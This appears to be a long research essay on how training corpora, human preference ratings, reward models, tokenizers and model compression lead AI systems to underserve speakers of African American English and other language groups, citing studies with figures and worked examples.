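Deas and colleagues counted African American English in 12 open corpora. They searched some in full and sampled the largest. The table shows some of the results.

| Corpus | Documents | Share labelled African American English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 3.2 billion | 0.01% |
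| FineWeb (sample) | 48.6 billion | 0.03% |
| C4, with block list | 365 million | 0.07% |
| C4, without block list | 395 million | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 20.8 billion | 0.18% |

FineWeb-Edu is an extreme case because its developers kept only educational material. Corpora with stricter filters generally contained less of the dialect, although they also differed in their sources. The estimate for RedPajama-v2 has a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish their corpora, so outsiders cannot repeat the count on them.

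Much of what remains is also unlike everyday African American English. About 12% of the dialect documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight word pieces with published hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues consider this an underestimate, because their lyrics collection was incomplete and spellings vary. But a run that short can be an ordinary phrase, so some matches may be coincidences. Lyrics are a real use of the dialect, but they are a performance, and nothing in the corpus marks their style as different from ordinary talk.

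Other documents seemed to be imitations. Among the C4 texts in which the annotators found dialect features, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Of these, 70% did not seem to be written by a human, and the rest included forum posts and posts from companies' social media accounts. One advertisement read, "Ball out by clicking the link below." The annotators could be mistaken about authorship. In an earlier study, they or similar annotators judged 21% of texts that people had written in the dialect to be unnatural or probably not human.

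The annotators also judged 28.9% of the dialect texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce, and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Their opinions varied widely. On stereotypes, they agreed no more often than chance would predict, so the 24.5% is a poor guide to what speakers in general would think. Both percentages were higher without the block list. The list therefore removes some text that speakers find offensive, along with a great deal that they might want to keep.

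Filtering changed which grammatical features of the dialect appeared in C4, as well as how much of the dialect remained. Before the block list was applied, the most common feature was leaving out a form of "to be", as in "he at home", but it was far less prominent afterwards. Some features that are common in speech, such as plurals without an "s", were very rare in both versions. A model trained on C4 would therefore learn an unusual mixture of the dialect's rules, even if every document were authentic.

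### What share would be right

Deas and colleagues call African American English underrepresented relative to US demographics. They found that it makes up at most about 0.2% of each corpus they examined, while Black people are about 12% of the US population. But population is a poor guide to how much of the dialect to expect in text, because many Black Americans do not speak it, those who do often write in mainstream English, and much of the English on the web comes from other countries. Only 51.3% of the pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled from C4 were on servers in the United States.

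An invented calculation shows how much the yardstick matters. If half of a corpus comes from Americans, 12% of those writers are Black, 60% of the Black writers speak the dialect, and they use it in 10% of what they publish online, the expected share is:

0.5 × 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36%

The measured 0.07% in C4 is about a fifth of the expected 0.36%, but less than a hundredth of the population share. Nobody has measured the last two quantities in the calculation, so the true expected share could be well above or below 0.36%. The calculation also assumes that Black Americans publish as much as others do, which is not true on Wikipedia.

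Even a proportional corpus might not serve everyone equally well, because in average-loss training a group that supplies 0.36% of the examples has very little influence on the model. For the argument about the digital divide, a better standard than proportionality is the amount of text a model needs to understand speakers of the dialect as well as it understands everyone else. That amount could be larger or smaller than a proportional share. Dolma's 0.12% amounts to about 3.1 million documents, and even if most are mislabelled, the rest is far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

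Some recent models identify the dialect's grammar well. De Timmerman and colleagues asked three versions of commercial models to detect the five features in their interview passages. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. These results weaken the inference that a model cannot handle the dialect because the dialect makes up a tiny share of the corpus. They do not show that the models serve its speakers as well as other users, since detecting a feature is easier than understanding what someone wants.

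### Whether more text would help

The models were less successful at using the dialect. When De Timmerman and colleagues asked them to continue the conversations, all three used fewer dialect features than the human speakers, and the version of Gemini that was best at detecting the features used the fewest.

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, found a pattern closer to caricature when they asked three models from 2024 to write interviews in the voice of African American speakers and compared the results with real interviews. Google's Gemma 2 overused a well-known marker, "ain't", which appeared in 254 of every 10,000 sentences, compared with 85 in the real interviews. It underused a subtler one, the "be" of "he be doing too much", which appeared in only 5, compared with 30. The invented life stories often featured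 absent fathers, street violence and escape through basketball, although some also expressed pride in Black history.

These results resemble the distortions in the corpora, but they do not prove that the corpora caused the results. Developers adjust models after initial training, and the instruction to play an African American speaker may itself have prompted stereotypes. To establish the cause, researchers could compare otherwise identical models, one trained on lyrics and advertisements, one on natural conversation, and one on neither.

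Whether more dialect text would help a model probably depends on the text and its purpose. Mohri and colleagues found that large models could learn something even from documents with their words in random order, so lyrics and forum posts may well teach a model vocabulary it needs to understand people. But they also point out that false material could do harm if it looks just like good material. Imitation dialect may be an example, because a post written by a soft-drink company carries no label identifying its source. If half the dialect text in a corpus is imitation, doubling the text from the same sources also doubles the imitation and makes the model's picture of the dialect no more accurate.

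Understanding the dialect and writing it are also separate goals. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. For those users, the most valuable addition to the training data would be natural conversation that helps a model understand the dialect, even if the model never writes in the dialect. Such conversations are mostly private, however, and Deas and colleagues warn that collecting them without the consent and involvement of the dialect's speakers could expose those speakers to new risks.

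## How human ratings carry one group's norms into a model

A model learns a group's norms from a training corpus only through what people happened to write. Preference data can convey those norms more directly, because a rater who considers one variety of English proper may choose the answer written in it. A model can also handle a dialect badly because its raters rarely saw it. The evidence for these two problems differs in strength.

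### How a choice becomes a score

Most raters are paid crowdworkers or contractors, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Each of their comparisons yields a prompt, two answers and a choice. A training program then adjusts the reward model until its scores reproduce the choices as closely as possible. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the scores of answers A and B into a probability:

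probability that a rater chooses A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Suppose two answers give the same advice, one in mainstream American English and one in African American English, and raters choose the mainstream one 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best if it scores the mainstream answer 0.41 higher, because e^0.41 is about 1.5, the ratio of 60 to 40.

Developers then train the chatbot to favour high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Under the standard penalty, ideal training multiplies the original odds of the mainstream answer by e^(score difference / penalty strength). If the chatbot used to write both versions equally often, it will now write the mainstream version 69% of the time with a penalty strength of 0.5, and 98% of the time with a weaker penalty of 0.1. Training can therefore amplify bias,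 turning a mild preference among raters into a near-total one in the chatbot.

More ratings would not solve this problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a large dataset averages out random errors but not a bias that many raters share. They hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that stressful working conditions might shift raters' choices. Their point about averaging also applies to shared norms of speech.

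### Who the raters are

Researchers know little about the people who make these choices. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found limited documentation for most preference datasets. One exception is PRISM, whose creators recorded raters' demographics in detail. Many datasets do not show which choices came from the same person, so outsiders cannot check whether speakers of African American English choose differently from other raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a 2023 study by Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models agreed most with people who were Western, white, college-educated and young.

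*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, then compared the results with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. The closest matches were with people from the South and people with less formal education, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward models simply copy a college-educated elite. The models ranked income groups in much the same order (an average correlation of 0.91), but their rankings of ethnic groups were much less similar (0.3), so the study gives little reason to think that reward models in general favour one ethnic group's opinions. Opinions are also separate from norms of speech, so a reward model could favour a group's political views and still give its grammar a low score.

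### Dialect marked as offensive

The clearest evidence that raters' norms reach a model comes from an older kind of rating, the judgments of offensiveness used to train toxicity classifiers. Mire and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labeled offensive. A 2022 study by Sap and others found that the labels also depended on raters' identities and beliefs. Two groups of raters could therefore produce different classifiers from the same posts.

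*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Halevy and colleagues in which toxicity detectors rated African American English as more toxic than equivalent mainstream text. The study also found that standard methods of removing bias from the model did not eliminate the difference.

The problem has continued since these studies. *How AI Fails* reports that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as text in mainstream English, and an average "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high. Average scores depend on content as well as dialect, so these ratios are weaker evidence than a comparison of texts with the same meaning would be. The paper also argues that the score does less harm than the threshold at which a platform acts on it. For example, if a harmless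 post scores 0.30 in mainstream English and 0.54 in African American English, a platform that removes everything above 0.5 will delete only the second version, while one with a threshold of 0.6 will keep both.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared texts with the same meaning, though for sentiment rather than toxicity. The researchers had Google's Gemini translate 17,479 tweets from African American English into mainstream English and back, then asked six chat models to label each version positive, negative or neutral. To reduce the effect of translation errors, they kept only tweets whose original and back-translated versions received the same label. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these tweets received a different label in mainstream English. This count includes changes in both directions, so it shows that dialect affects the models' judgments but not that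 it always makes them harsher.

### What reward models do with the dialect

Mire and colleagues checked whether similar reactions had entered reward models. They started with RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. People had chosen the better answer in some pairs, and in others the test's creators had matched an answer from a strong model with one from a weaker model. After Mire and colleagues removed examples containing computer code, 1,843 remained, nearly all in mainstream English.

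The researchers translated the prompts and answers into African American English with two sets of ten rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation. Because automatic translation can introduce errors, they also used 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. These pairs were mostly tweets and had no prompts, so the researchers could use them in only one of the comparisons. They ran 17 reward models on the texts.

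| Comparison | Who produced the dialect text | Result for the 17 reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking the better of two answers | Translation rules | 78% correct on average in mainstream English, 74% in African American English |
| Scoring the same answer in both varieties | Translation rules | All 17 scored the mainstream version higher |
| Scoring the same text in both varieties | People | 9 scored the dialect version higher, 6 the mainstream version, 2 showed no significant difference |
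| Scoring replies to a prompt in African American English | Translation rules | All 17 scored the mainstream reply higher |

Every model was less accurate on the dialect, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the loss was statistically significant for 12 of them. The average loss was 4 points, an increase from about 22 to 26 errors per 100. Some of the errors concerned safety. Given a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal highest when the text was in mainstream English, but scored the answer "1234" highest when it was in the dialect.

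In the last comparison in the table, the reward models preferred mainstream replies almost as strongly after dialect prompts (0.57 standard deviations on average) as after mainstream ones (0.62). A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to answer in mainstream English even when the user writes in dialect.

The translations are the main weakness of these results. When speakers of the dialect judged earlier output from the spelling rules, they gave it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. One translated answer to a division problem reads "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and a low score for that sentence may have little to do with African American English. The models had no consistent preference on text that people had written. Mire and colleagues suggest that this is partly because tweets without prompts are unlike the text reward models are trained on. Settling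 the question would require speakers of the dialect to write the prompts and answers themselves, which Mire and colleagues recommend.

Even if reward models handle African American English worse, raters' dislike of it may not be the reason. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the public datasets behind 13 of the models. The datasets' average scores for African American English were 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for texts that people had written in the dialect. Raters who rarely saw the dialect had few chances to rate it poorly. A reward model also usually starts out as a language model, so the way it scores the dialect may come from that model's training corpus, where genuine examples are scarce.

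In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found evidence of a problem before chat training. When nine language models without chat training read the same problem in African American English and mainstream English, the resulting adjustments to their parameters were less alike than those from two unrelated mainstream documents. Elle's results for reward models were mixed and do not fit a uniform bias against the dialect. Single words found only in African American English scored higher than words found only in mainstream English, while in full reasoning problems the penalty for dialect varied with the task and the model.

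Finished chat models also lean towards mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gave six models the first part of a tweet in African American English, and all six assigned a higher probability to a mainstream ending than to one in the dialect. The preference was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Part of the effect may arise because Gemini wrote the mainstream endings, and one language model's prose is probably easier for another to predict than a real tweet. When the researchers instead asked the models to choose an ending, Google's Gemma 3 picked the dialect one 63% of the time, but only 43% of the time on a separate set of tweets.

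### Open and hidden prejudice

Ratings can also correct a model's prejudices, but perhaps only those that raters notice. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a linguistics method in which listeners judge the same message in two languages or dialects. They gave 12 versions of language models a text in either African American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or mainstream English, and measured how likely the model was to describe the writer with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race.

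The models linked the dialect to more negative adjectives than Americans had chosen for African Americans in any survey since 1933. In invented criminal trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used mainstream English. They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was not trained on human ratings, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. They rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive).

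| Average rating of adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the prompt names African Americans | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| When the prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open stereotypes improved greatly, while the small change in the hidden ones was not statistically significant, so feedback widened the gap between the two. Hofmann and colleagues argue that this happens because people recognise open racism and mark it down, whereas common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two varieties equally. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single pair of models that may differ in more than feedback.

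Later work has found the hidden prejudice in newer models, though often in a weaker form. Abdullah and Orji used 260 matched sentences to test how ten open models would describe a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. African American English made negative adjectives about 17% more likely on average. When they replaced the dialect difference with a trivial one, such as liking red or blue, the shifts were only modestly smaller. For roommates, the dialect made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely, so some of the effect may be a general reaction to unfamiliar text. Still, all ten models linked the dialect to more negative descriptions of roommates. Because the main results combine models with and without chat training, they do not show whether feedback leaves hidden prejudice in place.

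Abdullah and Orji also included two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Pidgin, which many people look down on, attracted more negative adjectives than mainstream American English, but Nigerian Standard English attracted fewer. This suggests the models respond to a variety's prestige as well as to its association with Black speakers. The evidence is tentative because a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences.

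Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that a language model showed stronger prejudice when it saw tweets in both dialects together than when it saw one at a time. Additional training reduced the bias for some traits when the model judged tweets one at a time, but did not reliably reduce it in direct comparisons. Some developers now use a language model instead of human raters to compare answers. If the effect extends from judging writers to judging answers, this practice could add dialect bias to the preference data even where no human rater shares it.

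### When mainstream English is what the user wants

A preference for mainstream English can serve the user. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter usually wants an interview, and many employers expect mainstream English. If the chatbot writes the letter in African American English because the user wrote the request that way, the user could miss out on the job. The employer's norm may be unfair, but the user did not ask the chatbot to challenge it.

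In a private message, however, the preference for mainstream English works against the user's purpose. If someone types "Imma stay in my room" to a friend and the software changes it to "I'm going to stay in my room", the information is the same but the message no longer sounds like its writer.

Black users disagree about how far AI should adopt their way of speaking. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) asked 13 Black Americans to write a piece of gossip as if texting a best friend. The researchers then had ChatGPT continue each story in the same tone and discussed the result with each participant.

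Some participants wanted AI to use African American English. One said this would make the technology more inclusive, and another wanted it to imitate African American conversation more. Problems with existing tools strengthen their case. Participants described autocorrect turning their messages into nonsense and spellcheckers underlining their names, and some said the constant correction made them doubt their own English.

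Others objected to the imitation. One participant called ChatGPT's continuation "almost disrespectful" and compared it to the dialogue in 1970s films with Black characters. Better imitation might not satisfy her, because she also felt that the software was making assumptions about her and repeating her community's language. She still wanted AI to understand the dialect, and thought it might sometimes use the dialect in replies if it could avoid stereotypes. Many participants valued help with professional writing, and one suggested that such help could get an application past automated screening. The study had only 13 participants, recruited largely through the lead researcher's own networks, so it can show participants' reasons but not how common each view is.

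In a larger survey, reported in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English AI should use in seven situations. Respondents generally favoured either mainstream English or an option to choose the variety themselves, but their preferences depended on the situation. They preferred mainstream English for email and were more willing to let the software adapt to them automatically for text messages.

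Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge dialect text written by three language models, without knowing who or what had written it. On average, the participants rated it at least as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and mostly neither mocking nor offensive. One exception was Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which they rated as slightly mocking. These judgments were more favorable than some in Basoah and colleagues' study, possibly because the models had first been given several real examples of the dialect. They had done poorly without them.

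These preferences concern only which variety of English AI writes in. They do not justify a reward model that picks the wrong answer more often when the question is in African American English, since a user who wants a cover letter in mainstream English still needs the chatbot to understand the request. They also do not justify a hiring system that treats an applicant's dialect as a sign of low ability.

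Evaluators should judge a model's style preferences by whether they change with the user's purpose. The dialect of a prompt is only a rough guide to the style the user wants, because people may use informal language to ask for a formal letter. They may also want a chatbot to address them in mainstream English but not to rewrite their own messages that way.

A reward model can fail this test even if none of its raters is prejudiced. In an invented dataset, 80% of the comparisons concern formal writing, where raters choose the mainstream version 90% of the time. The other 20% concern private messages, where they choose it only 30% of the time. Overall, the mainstream version wins 78% of the comparisons:

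(0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 78%

A reward model that learns only this overall pattern will favour mainstream English in private messages too, even though most of the people who rated those messages did not. Reward models take both the prompt and the answer as input, so they could learn to treat the two situations differently. They would need enough private messages in the dialect, rated by people who know how such messages should sound.

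## How developers' choices decide whose needs are served

Even with better training text and fairer ratings, an AI system would not serve every group equally well. Premise 3 of the argument is that developers' choices also create differences in how well a system serves each group. Four choices matter here, and a developer can make them all without thinking about race: what the model predicts, how developers measure success, how the model splits text into pieces, and how developers shrink it to make it cheaper to run.

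### What to predict

Many US hospitals offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Need is hard to quantify, so developers choose a proxy, a substitute measure already in the records. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that used the cost of care as its proxy. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, without using race as an input.

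The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors. Because the score predicted cost, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the score that automatically flagged patients for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

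Black patients made up 17.7% of those flagged. That share rose to 46.5% in a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This is an ideal that no working model reached, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target from total cost to chronic conditions raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%.

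Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment but did little to correct the scores. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The difference could easily be due to chance.

After the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm as part of a product called Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. In a statement collected by the AI Incident Database, UnitedHealth replied that the model predicted cost well and was only one of many pieces of information used to choose patients. The civil liberties group NYCLU reports that the researchers later removed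 84% of the bias by combining past spending with other measures, though this does not show that hospitals adopted the change.

The evidence comes from one algorithm at one medical center, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) emphasizes. Cost was a common target, however. Obermeyer and colleagues note that an actuarial society judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. Checking for the problem may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that compares possible targets using the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

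### What to measure

Developers use average test scores to decide what to improve next, so these scores can favour large groups, just as training on average loss does. For example, 5% of a product's users might face an error rate of 30%, while the other 95% face one of 5%.

- Now: (5% × 30%) + (95% × 5%) = 6.25%
- After halving the minority's error rate to 15%: 5.50%, an improvement of 0.75 points
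- After cutting the majority's error rate to 4%: 5.30%, an improvement of 0.95 points

If a team can do only one of these projects and its managers judge by the average error rate, it will choose the one that helps the majority. That project prevents one error per 100 requests for each majority user, while the other would have prevented 15 per 100 for each minority user.

The team's choice is defensible if the goal is to lower the average error rate, which counts every error equally, whoever suffers it. If 1,000 users make one request each, the majority's project prevents 9.5 errors and the minority's prevents 7.5. A team that tracked its worst-served group would choose the minority's project, because the majority's project leaves that group's error rate at 30%. With these error rates, the minority's project would also lower the average more if the minority made up more than 6.25% of users.

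Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, showed how much a yardstick can change priorities. They scored how well technologies such as machine translation served the world, and gave each language a weight:

weight of a language = (its speakers)^τ / (sum of the same quantity over all languages)

The parameter τ sets how languages are weighted, from equal weight per speaker at τ = 1 to equal weight per language at τ = 0. If one language has 100 million speakers and another has 1 million, the smaller one gets 1% of the weight at τ = 1, 9% at τ = 0.5 and 50% at τ = 0. When Blasi and colleagues applied different weightings to the same performance data, the languages where improvements were most valuable changed. Weighting by speakers favoured languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology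 already served fairly well. A mixed weighting favoured Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and weighting languages equally favoured those of small communities, such as Warlpiri in Australia.

Some groups are left out of the average entirely. The standard question-answering tests that Blasi and colleagues identified covered at most 17 languages, so a developer who relied on them could not have seen failures in any other language.

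### How text becomes tokens

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. The developer builds the tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text. Sequences that appear often in the sample become single tokens, and rarer ones stay split into several tokens. Many companies charge software developers by the token, and a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once.

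The same sentence therefore costs more in some languages. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens in professional translations of 1,997 English news sentences. The table shows how many tokens each language needed per English token.

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-5 family) | Google (Gemma 3) | Alibaba (Qwen3) | DeepSeek | Mistral (Tekken) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
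| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.73 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.22 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 2.27 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 14.32 |

A sentence that takes 20 tokens in English would take about 65 in Khmer with OpenAI's tokenizer and 286 with Mistral's. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that, with the same OpenAI tokenizer, Amharic takes 6.8 times as many tokens as English, Yoruba 3.1 times and Haitian Creole 1.8 times. Câmara runs a company that develops competing models, but the tokenizers are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

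For one person asking short questions, the extra cost is tiny. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated programming help into five languages and calculated that 1,000 short inputs would cost 18 cents more in Yoruba than in English at OpenAI's GPT-4o prices. The loss of capacity is more serious. A model with a limit of 128,000 tokens can fit only as much Yoruba text as would take about 54,000 tokens in English, so a tutoring program would run out of room much sooner in a long lesson.

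In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) estimated that a service handling a million queries a month would pay $1.35 million a year in Amharic and $183,000 in English. These figures compare equal numbers of words, which probably exaggerates the cost of languages that express more in each word. For example, Somide's Zulu-to-English ratio is 2.26, while Câmara's, based on the same text in both languages, is 1.62.

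Developers can reduce these ratios. With the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4, Somide's ratio for Amharic falls from 7.36 to 2.47. But for the N'Ko script of West Africa, it stayed between 8.7 and 8.9 with all four tokenizers in Somide's cost comparison. Serval built experimental tokenizers from different mixtures of English and French. With no French in the sample, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English, and with 25% French it needed 1.17 times as many. Adding more French helped little and began to increase the number of tokens English needed. However, a vocabulary for hundreds of languages cannot give each of them a quarter of the sample.

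Tokenization matters much less within English. Elle found that African American English took an average of only 0.07 more tokens per word than mainstream American English. To test whether this small difference affected accuracy, Elle had nine models process both varieties one character at a time. The accuracy gap between the varieties widened in five models and narrowed in four. A better tokenizer would therefore probably change little for speakers of African American English. Token counts measure cost and capacity, not the quality of answers, although Serval cites a study of 16 African languages in which models tended to be less accurate in languages whose words were split into more tokens.

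### How developers shrink a model

Large models are expensive to run, so developers often compress them before release. One method is pruning, in which they remove parts of the model and then retrain some of what remains. They usually accept the smaller version if its average performance does not drop much.

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, examined the differences behind that average. They removed layers (stages of processing) two at a time from the part of a speech recognition system that handles sound. After each cut, they retrained the component that connects that part to a language model, then tested the system on 26,417 recordings from speakers who had reported their ethnicity. The table gives word error rates for the version that began with 32 layers. The word error rate is the number of words the system substituted, dropped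 or inserted, divided by the number spoken.

| Layers removed | All speakers | Black | White | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 20.1% | 19.2% | 19.0% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 22.7% | 22.5% | 22.1% | 16.3% |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 31.7% | 33.9% | 33.5% | 26.5% |

Removing two layers made the system cheaper to run and slightly better on average, but worse for Black speakers. A developer who checked only the average would have seen no reason to keep those layers. Removing eight layers widened the gap in error rates between Black and White speakers from 6.6 to 19.3 percentage points, and the error rate for Black speakers rose from 1.3 to 1.6 times the rate for White speakers.

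Extra training that took little compute lowered every group's error rate but helped the best-served group more. After the researchers removed ten layers from the model, this training lowered error rates by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 points for Black speakers.

The early result, in which the average does not show the harm, is fragile. The rise for Black speakers was 0.9 points, and the researchers trained each version only once, so another run might give a different figure. The result also appeared only in the largest of three systems; in the smaller two, the first cut visibly worsened the average. On a second collection of recordings, which had labels for accent but not for race, speakers with Indian and other South Asian accents had about 1.4 times the error rate of US speakers both before and after pruning. Compression therefore does not always widen a relative gap, and a developer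 has to measure each group to know whether it has. That requires recordings with demographic labels, which many developers may not have.

### Power or market size

Power is one explanation for all four choices. In *How language gaps constrain generative AI development*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a US research organization, Ta and Turner Lee (2023) describe language as a source of power and cite the laws against Black literacy that most Confederate states passed in the 1800s. They argue that inclusive AI needs technical leaders and developers who reflect linguistic diversity. On this view, the people who build and fund AI notice their own needs first and choose targets, tests and vocabularies to match.

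The rival explanation is that market size and cost are enough to explain whose needs are served. To raise revenue and cut costs, a company will improve its product for the largest or richest group of customers, whoever its engineers are. It will build models to predict the things its customers will pay to know, and it will compress those models as far as it can while keeping average performance acceptable.

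The hospital algorithm fits the second explanation fairly well. Government Technology describes contracts that pass the financial risk of patients' care to doctors and hospitals, which gives them a reason to want cost forecasts. But profit cannot be the whole reason, because Obermeyer and colleagues point out that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar algorithms. Cost was also convenient to use because insurance claims already recorded it.

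Blasi and colleagues found that the approximate economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on it better than the number of speakers did. They also found that papers covering more languages were not cited more often, so researchers had little professional reason to look beyond English. Rich populations are both better customers and more powerful, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the link with economic output.

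Small languages make it easier to tell the two explanations apart. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained about 30% of the variation in the number of models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, had as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria. Several Sámi languages of northern Europe also had far more models than their number of speakers would predict, as did Latin, which has no market of native speakers.

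Market size cannot easily explain these cases. Occhini and colleagues attribute them to institutions, including European Union support for minority languages and the academic prestige of dead languages. Developers' tastes may also matter. In 2013, Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, when it had none for Somali or Igbo. Living near the industry does not seem to help a community, since California has a cluster of languages with no models. These counts are limited evidence about companies, because many of the models are free research projects and some may work badly.

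The token counts are harder to interpret. In Serval's comparison, the French company Mistral has the lowest ratio for French and the highest for Chinese, while the Chinese companies do best on Chinese. These companies may be serving their own needs, but they are also likely to have many customers in their home countries. The Hindi counts are ambiguous in the same way. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that a Hindi text took 4.78 times as many tokens as English with OpenAI's GPT-4 tokenizer, but only 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's. An American company therefore made most of the improvement, and India is a very large market. The Indian company Sarvam then reached 1.31, but its customers are largely Indian too.

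Which of the four choices would change if a developer replaced its staff with a team that perfectly represented its users, while its customers, prices and investors stayed the same?

The team would probably notice more problems. An engineer whose relatives avoid doctors might ask whether low spending really means good health, and a Black engineer might try the pruned speech system and find that it had become worse. If the old team had simply overlooked a problem and the fix is cheap, noticing it could be enough. Some evidence from medicine suggests that staff matter even when incentives do not change. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. However, treating patients is a different job from designing software.

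Where a fix costs money, the new team would face the same pressures as the old one. In the example with error rates of 30% and 5%, improving the product for the majority would still prevent more errors, and would therefore earn more if each error loses the same revenue. On a proportionally representative team of 20, a minority that makes up 5% of users has one member. If all 20 vote for the project that helps people like themselves, the minority's project loses 19 to 1. Proportional representation therefore gives a small group about the same weight as it already has in the average, unless its member can persuade the others or has the authority to overrule them.

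Different incentives could lead the same team to serve different needs. Engineers would have a commercial reason to predict illness if hospitals' contracts rewarded better health among the sickest patients. If buyers of speech software demanded an error limit for every group, developers would have to test each group's error rate before pruning. The European Union's support for small languages suggests that outside funding can also shift developers' priorities, even where there are few customers.

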